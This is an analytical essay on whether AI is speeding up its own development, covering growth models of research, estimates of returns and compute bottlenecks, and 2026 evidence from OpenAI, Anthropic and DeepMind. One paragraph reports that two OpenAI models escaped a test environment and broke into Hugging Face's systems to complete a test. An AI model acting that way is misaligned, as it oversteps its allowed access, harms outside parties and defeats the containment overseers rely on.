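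AI research falls between chess, where results are quick to check, and fields where it takes years to learn whether a judgement was good. A test can show within minutes whether new code runs faster, and a training run can show within days or weeks whether a new method predicts text better. It is much harder to check whether a line of research deserves another six months, or whether a new model has become wiser or just more persuasive. Self-improvement should therefore go fastest where checking is quick and easy, and a system could become excellent at writing efficient code long before it became good at deciding what to build.

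## When would self-improvement speed up, and when would it run down?

Economists already had an equation for research in which ideas get harder to find, and several groups have now applied it to AI. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use it as the starting point for a series of models of AI progress. It needs two quantities. Software efficiency, A, is the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do. Research effort, R, is the amount of research going on at a given time, whether people or machines do it. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, the equation is:

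growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The parameter λ (lambda) describes how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the rate of progress. Modellers usually allow for a lower value, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The parameter β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, doubling the research effort makes progress 1.62 times as fast. Doubling software efficiency, with the same effort, slows progress to 0.71 times its former pace, because the easiest improvements have already been made.

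As long as people do the research, R grows only when laboratories hire. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, since software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

With the same numbers, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 1.62, because there are more researchers, and by 0.71, because ideas are harder to find. The net effect is 1.15, so progress speeds up. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.7, the net effect would be 0.87 and progress would slow down. Most writers express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is 1.4 in the first case and about 0.71 in the second. When r is exactly 1, the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth is exponential.

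### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 6 months. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so the next two take 5.2 and 4.5 months. If λ − β is −0.2, each takes about 1.15 times as long as the last.

| Growth in software efficiency | Months if λ − β = 0.2 | Months if λ − β = 0 | Months if λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 | 6 | 6 |
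| 8-fold | 15.8 | 18 | 20.8 |
| 32-fold | 23.2 | 30 | 40.4 |
| about 1,000-fold | 34.8 | 60 | 121 |
| about 1,000,000-fold | 43.5 | 120 | 605 |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to about 46 months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. In the slowing case, efficiency still rises a thousandfold in ten years, but the next thousandfold increase takes another forty years.

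The value of r alone does not determine these dates. If λ and β were both half as large, at 0.35 and 0.25, r would still be 1.4, but λ − β would be only 0.1, and the infinite point would move from 46 months to about 90. Two forecasters can therefore agree on r but disagree by years about how long an intelligence explosion would take.

Practical limits would end the process well before month 46. In the accelerating case, the sixth doubling takes three months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single training run can already take three months or more. After a 32-fold gain, each further doubling would therefore have to take less time than it now takes to train a model. Laboratories could partly avoid this constraint by repeatedly improving a model they had already trained, or by finding methods that need shorter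 runs, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

Software improvements also have limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code running on a chip uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double its efficiency. They also expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the process than others, which would produce what they call growth spurts. If two stages of training use equal resources and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can never more than double. A laboratory that measured r during such a spurt might find it well above 1 and wrongly conclude that the acceleration would last.

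### How large is r?

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they estimated that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

This figure implies a high value of r, even though it seems to count against an intelligence explosion. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the computing power of a chip rose about a millionfold between 1971 and 2011, while investment rose 18-fold. An 18-fold rise is a little over four doublings and a millionfold rise is about twenty, so each doubling of investment produced nearly five doublings of computing power. (80,000 Hours describes this as a fivefold gain per doubling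 of investment, but its own figures imply about 27-fold.) So r was close to 5 even though ideas in chip design got much harder to find. This did not lead to runaway growth because better chips did not by themselves produce more chip designers.

Researchers estimate r for AI software in much the same way. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the extra effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. This figure is based mainly on the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, combined with three estimates based on training. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year.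 The ratio of the two growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. A 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues gave 0.83. For computer vision, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used 1.2, and Ho and Whitfill found 1.26 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models was 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gave a range of 1 to 4 for several fields and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Ho and Whitfill think the data are too weak to settle the question and that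 researchers should run experiments.

The growth rate of efficiency is the weakest of these measurements. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training in small models, to 10-fold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, the low figure gives an r of about 0.4 and the high one gives 2.1. The estimates do not all measure the same thing, but choosing a different one can easily change a modeller's conclusion about whether self-improvement speeds up or runs down.

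Research effort is difficult to measure too. Tadepalli counts staff, but laboratories were also buying chips for experiments while they were hiring, and some of the progress must have come from those chips. An estimate that credits all of it to people will overstate what extra AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Data raise a similar difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text and expensive material written for later training. If Millidge is right, extra researchers could reproduce past gains only by also making good data, which is easier in mathematics and coding than in biology.

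### How big could a software-only explosion be?

If r is above 1, progress would accelerate, but the total gain depends on how long r stays above 1. Davidson, of the Oxford research institute Forethought, modelled both the strength of the feedback and how quickly other constraints weaken it. According to 80,000 Hours, he estimated in March 2025 that a software-only intelligence explosion would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and might fit in as many as ten.

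Three years of progress in one year would be a large gain, though modest compared with the growth in a formula that reaches infinity. The number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year, so 80,000 Hours calculates that 10 million digital workers would become about 270 million within the year. Each worker would also improve by more than the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.

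Chan and colleagues get a faster result by holding r constant. They take Ho and Whitfill's values to be between 1.2 and 1.9, and calculate that, if no other bottleneck appears, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. In the worked example above, progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 42 months, when efficiency has risen 100,000-fold. r seems unlikely to stay constant over such a range, so Davidson's approach, in which the feedback weakens, is more believable, though his numbers still depend on guesses about how quickly it weakens.

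Both calculations also extrapolate far beyond the historical evidence. Chan and colleagues estimate that, with full automation, even the current rate of efficiency gains would expand the automated research workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Nobody has observed what happens to λ when a field gains so many researchers so quickly.

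### Before automation is complete

The simple equation assumes that AI already does all the research and treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that it implies enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work a chip does on those tasks.

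An explosion in self-improvement requires AI both to need ever less compute for the tasks it can already do and to learn new ones, with the returns on both above 1. If it only becomes more efficient, progress is limited by how fast people do the remaining tasks. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to do more work.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of long and short tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work still left to people, which puts the returns on capability at 3.45. The calculation assumes that METR's tasks resemble the work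 of a laboratory and that only a task's length decides whether AI can do it, but some short tasks, such as choosing a research direction in an afternoon, may still be very hard to automate.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, and efficiency was the weaker side in 80 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A more informative result is that the growth rate of efficiency alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while the other five inputs together account for 24 per cent.

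Cunningham and colleagues test whether the loop can already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In past data, gaining one point took roughly 15 per cent more computing, or an equivalent gain in efficiency. They take r to be 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must then increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

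Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the experience of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came with those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent to their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer is too high, so the true figure is probably even lower. They conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over that period. But 9 per cent is an average, and each point seems to add more as models improve, so the latest points may have added considerably more than the earliest.

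Their models also allow algorithms to accelerate while the broader abilities that matter to the economy improve at their usual speed.

### Can cleverness replace chips?

Most estimates of r leave out experiments. AI researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, so they train a model to find out. Training requires chips, and in a software-only explosion the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. If progress depends on experiments, a million artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to become available.

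Economists analyse this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi company with ten cars and a thousand drivers can run only ten taxis at a time, so the elasticity between cars and drivers is zero. A farmer who finds hand weeding too expensive can buy weedkiller instead, so the elasticity between labour and weedkiller is high. More exactly, the elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If it is 1 or more, increasing one input can raise output without limit while the other stays fixed. If it is below 1, output reaches a ceiling.

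The ceiling on the speed of software progress may be low or extremely high, depending on the elasticity. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. In the version of the formula that gives chips and labour equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ (sigma) is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, progress could become at most twice as fast, while at 0.9 it could become 512 times as fast. Evidence that chips and researchers are complements, meaning that the elasticity is below 1, would show that a ceiling exists but not whether AI would reach it soon.

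Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, so they looked at how much the companies increased their computing per employee in response. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that researchers and chips can replace each other quite easily. If so, extra AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, provided that r was high enough.

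They then assumed instead that only experiments close in size to the largest current models are informative. As those models grow, each useful experiment needs more computing, so its price rises even while computing gets cheaper. With the same data, the estimated elasticity became −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so adding researchers without adding large experiments would be like adding drivers without adding taxis. More efficient software wouldn't help, since it improves the experiments and the largest models in equal proportion. In that case, an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and then a constant human staff could produce one without AI.

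Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is correct. The data are better for the first, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changed in their data, which is a serious weakness in a study of how companies choose that number. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimated elasticity, but a ratio that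 changed over the years would, and the companies do not publish it.

Later work has not settled the matter, though several studies support the idea that size matters. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, finds that the improvements that help large models most also need the most computing to discover and test. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites reports from practitioners that many ideas that do well in small experiments work poorly in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an extreme case where better algorithms help only as long as a laboratory has enough training compute to use them. In that case, software progress on a fixed stock of chips would stop at a definite level, however many researchers worked on it.

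On the other side, Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more capable researchers might do this better. If artificial scientists could learn as much from an experiment one-thousandth of the full size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many useful experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that giving an AI research agent faster chips for eight projects produced no consistent improvement. An automated reviewer's average score for the agent's papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that the agent was poor at designing experiments and that computing power was not holding it back. This is good evidence about that agent, but an excellent researcher might run out of ideas for small experiments and then be held back by computing power.

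*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that computing came up as a limiting factor in eleven of its interviews and data in five. Some of the researchers interviewed expected engineers to overcome the shortage of computing, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

An experiment inside a laboratory would tell us more than another analysis of old company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and comparing what they achieve. As a cheaper alternative, they propose asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

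### McGrew's one-time gain

Bob McGrew managed research at OpenAI until 2024 and now runs an industrial start-up called Arda. In November 2026 he argued on the *No Priors* podcast that full automation would bring one large improvement and then stop helping. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* ("Superintelligence runs up against the physical world", 2026) summarizes the interview in Ukrainian.

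McGrew disagrees that progress would double if AI did half of the research, become ten times as fast if it did 90 per cent, and a hundred times as fast if it did 99 per cent. He thinks researchers were not the scarce input. Even in 2024, he said, the number of chips, their location and the networks connecting them held OpenAI back more than the number of engineers. He estimated that laboratories now get about 35 per cent of the discoveries they could get from their chips. Fully automated research might raise this to 90 per cent, a gain he compared to the step from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90 to 99 per cent would then make little difference.

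On these figures, the useful amount of computing rises by a factor of 2.6. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5 in the growth equation, progress would almost double in speed. If nothing else changed, it would then slow as ideas got harder to find, returning to its original pace once software efficiency had risen slightly less than fourfold. McGrew's conclusion follows from his premises.

McGrew's most doubtful premise is that the 100 per cent mark is fixed. Better researchers might learn more from each experiment as well as keep the chips busy with good ones. If someone finds a way to get the same answer with a tenth of the computing, the best possible output of those chips rises tenfold, and a laboratory at 90 per cent of the old optimum has plenty of room to improve. McGrew is right if useful experiments must stay close to the size of the largest models, which is Whitfill and Wu's second assumption,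 but wrong if small experiments are informative enough. Unlike most participants in this debate, he has seen from the inside how a leading laboratory uses its chips, but the summary does not include a method for the 35 or 90 per cent figures.

Some evidence also suggests that chips are valuable in research for more than running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Those chips could have run experiments, so the company presumably believes that the agents' additional labour is worth more, at least for now. However, the share may have started out very small, so its growth does not show that OpenAI would make the same choice once it had millions of artificial researchers.

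McGrew's limit also moves whenever a laboratory buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add to their model a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for chips and data that make AI better still. Growth could then sustain itself even if software improvements on fixed chips would run down. Suppose that AI does all the research, that experiments are not the bottleneck, and that the stock of chips doubles every year. The growth equation implies that software efficiency will eventually double once a year if r is 0.5. If r is 0.8, it will double four times a year, because each new batch of chips sets off a long series of software improvements before the effect fades. Without new chips, improvement would run down in both cases because r is below 1.

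## Is AI already speeding up its own development, and has the singularity begun?

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of AI development, and at Anthropic they had probably made progress noticeably faster. Nobody has shown that this speed-up is self-reinforcing, as an intelligence explosion would require. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which measure different things and publish only part of what they find. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have gone further and said that the singularity is here or very close.

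### How much of the research can AI do?

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on daily work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own, complete research tasks without human help. It groups the tasks by how long a person would need. In October, agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The proportional gain was therefore larger for the longer tasks.

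The trend is hard to interpret because people at OpenAI chose which tasks to give the agents. Researchers may hold back work they expect an agent to get wrong, which would inflate the success rate. They may also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves a finished model to its users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete both unaided about one time in five. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said humans are still central to AI development.

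These results are far below what many forecasts suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with extrapolations of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80 per cent success, the horizon extrapolated from test scores was 33 times as long as the one Naam found in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than a benchmark. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to a model. But it doesn't show that research hasn't sped up, because an agent that completes half of the short tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time.

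Figures on how much people use the agents are even weaker evidence of progress. In September, OpenAI was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed out that this measures running time and does not show that research had become three times as fast. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the researchers' use of agents at list prices. Both figures measure input, so they rise even when an agent spends all night on a useless experiment.

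### Why ten times the code is not ten times the progress

Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, according to a lecture Clark (2026) published in *Import AI 477*. The development of finished models could speed up by much less. For example, if coding took 40 per cent of researchers' time and AI made it ten times as fast, while the rest of their work took as long as before, a 100-hour job would take 64 hours. The researchers would then work 1.56 times as fast.

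Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and computing power are equally important, so that the rate of software progress rises with the square root of each, then 1.56 times the labour on the same chips makes software improve 1.25 times as fast. If half of all progress used to come from training on more chips, and the company keeps adding chips at the same rate, then overall progress is only about 13 per cent faster.

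| What speeds up | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 10 |
| All of the researchers' work | 1.56 |
| Improvement in software | 1.25 |
| Overall progress in AI capability | 1.13 |

The inputs are invented. A laboratory could do better by choosing projects that need a lot of code and little else. It could also do worse, because ten times as much code may include many programs that nobody would have bothered to write before, and some that nobody uses.

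The number of completed tasks in OpenAI's report is a better measure of progress than the amount of code written, but a task's value depends on what the researchers do next. If AI finishes the easy tasks and people still have to wait for a large experiment, the number of completed tasks can double with little effect on the date of the next model.

### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

Finding out whether progress itself has sped up requires looking at the models. METR did this at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. The report's main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

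METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this estimate.

The result depends on how one analyses the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, on which AI should improve fastest.

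METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help its competitors.

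In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document said it was plausible that the company had passed that mark, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

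### What a doubling would imply

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) derives this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by working backward through the steps in the table. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Suppose again that software and extra computing each used to supply half of all progress. If computing grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI. If labour and experiments are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, to between four and nine times its previous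 level. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is about ten times as much labour.

Anthropic's staff informally say that AI multiplies their output by about twelve, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the tenfold figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tenfold figure assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and Whitfill and Wu could not establish how well one can replace the other. Self-reports may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues thought so even when Anthropic's engineers reported only a fourfold gain.

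Whatever the exact multiple, Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has passed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI has automated some of the research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, in the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Misleading statements in such a filing can have legal consequences, so this one deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

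### A new training method could explain much of this

AI assistance may not have caused the acceleration. In late 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies train these models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, argues that reinforcement learning explains both Anthropic's acceleration and an earlier one at OpenAI.

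On the Epoch index, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and then held steady. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had produced a second doubling, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year or so later than OpenAI.

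Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived. It stressed that several things had changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing spent on each answer. One of the four measures it examined, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on this kind of problem. If so, some of the acceleration on other tests reflects what companies chose to train for.

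METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, since it accepts that factors other than AI assistance played a larger role at first. They disagree about why Anthropic's models are still improving so quickly. The public scores alone can't settle this, because a new training method can raise the pace for a long time, as it did at OpenAI. METR's judgement deserves some weight because it saw other evidence, but METR called that judgement substantially uncertain.

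Better tests would help, but they are getting harder to build. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving but becoming harder to measure.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another kind of measurement doesn't use test questions. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that AI companies use the measure for shared safety standards.

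In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models for METR. All the models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast.

Some of this contrast probably reflects how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once.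 gw therefore suggests that OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and then used the chips it had accumulated. gw doesn't insist on this explanation, but thinks any other has to be better. That seems right, since the date fits and the explanation doesn't require any help from AI.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code was small. The figure of seven comes from fitting two straight lines to the data, which is a reasonable way to find a change of pace but can't show whether the pace is still increasing.

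Even an accurate loss figure misses much of what makes a model useful. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but also notes that the measure completely leaves out the second stage of training.

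The reverse has now happened as well. OpenAI's loss has broken sharply from its trend, while the Epoch index and a similar index from METR have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis that METR offered in early December to explain the gap. The hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model could be much better at prediction without being ahead by the same margin on tests. Until someone confirms this, "seven times as fast" describes only how quickly the loss is falling, not the speed of AI progress.

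### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's October safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the research with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

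In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two statements can both be true. Ord defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include a laboratory whose engineers rely on AI for most of their code, even if its overall pace hasn't changed. AI may also have become more useful in the weeks between the two statements. But a company has reasons to be cautious in a safety report, where a finding of acceleration might oblige it to take new precautions, and to sound impressive in an interview. The report deserves more weight because it describes what the company examined.

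DeepMind's finding also doesn't contradict METR's. DeepMind and Anthropic may be using AI differently. METR said a 1.3-fold speed-up at Anthropic would not surprise it, and a speed-up of that size would be easy to miss in another company's data.

### What Altman and Clark said

Altman first declared the singularity in July 2026, on the podcast *Relentless*. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He added that he and his colleagues used to talk about such a moment over lunch, but not seriously. The remarks ABC News quoted contain no measurements.

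A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for material that would help them complete the test. The incident is striking evidence that models can carry out a long plan without supervision, but it doesn't show that they can improve themselves.

Clark made a fuller case on 17 October, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He told economists and bankers that "the singularity is here", and quoted Vinge's 1993 prediction that progress would be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it. Besides the growth in Anthropic's code, he cited AI solutions to longstanding mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize. In biology,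 researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find possible drugs, some of which were already in trials. AI systems were also increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment remotely.

These examples show that AI can make discoveries, including very important ones in mathematics, but not whether discoveries are arriving faster than before. Clark acknowledged that research productivity had been falling for half a century in most countries, and his claim that science as a whole will now speed up is a prediction.

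In December, Altman placed the singularity slightly in the future. He said on *The a16z Show* that he agreed with people in San Francisco who think that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). He said that current models were obviously capable of new discoveries and that the next generation, with enough computing power, would invent things that had been impossible before, from new chips to space elevators. He also pointed to start-ups in which two or three founders direct a huge number of AI agents, which he said had not been possible at that scale a year earlier (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

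AI did not become less capable between July and December, so Altman must have used the word loosely at least once. Both men lead companies that benefit when people believe AI is about to transform the world. That is a reason to treat their claims with caution, but not to dismiss them, especially since Altman argued in the December interview for limits on how fast and how far self-improvement should go. He described this as a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

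### Has the singularity begun?

In the accelerating-change sense, the answer is a qualified yes for AI itself. Its capabilities have improved faster since reasoning models arrived, and probably faster again at Anthropic since late 2025. But this school has always held that technology speeds up its own progress, so another increase in pace would not mark the start of the singularity. Clark's lecture fits this sense best, although its title, *Inside the Event Horizon*, uses the name of a different one.

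The event-horizon sense is the hardest to test. Altman said he could not confidently predict what 2029 would look like, and that people have poor intuitions about what models much smarter than themselves could do, yet in the same interview he predicted that the common cold would disappear and that society would become much richer. Forecasters do struggle with AI. When OpenAI published its loss data, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This gap in knowledge is real, but people also could not predict the details of many earlier technologies. Vinge's version also requires greater-than-human minds to be driving progress, and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

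The measurements bear most directly on the singularity in the sense of an intelligence explosion. They show that the feedback loop exists, because AI does research that goes into later models. For an explosion, the loop would also have to keep increasing the pace, from double to triple and beyond, without a matching increase in chips or staff. METR's findings at Anthropic so far look like a single change from one steady rate to another. An explosion might well look the same in its first year, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. The evidence therefore does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun, though nobody can rule it out.

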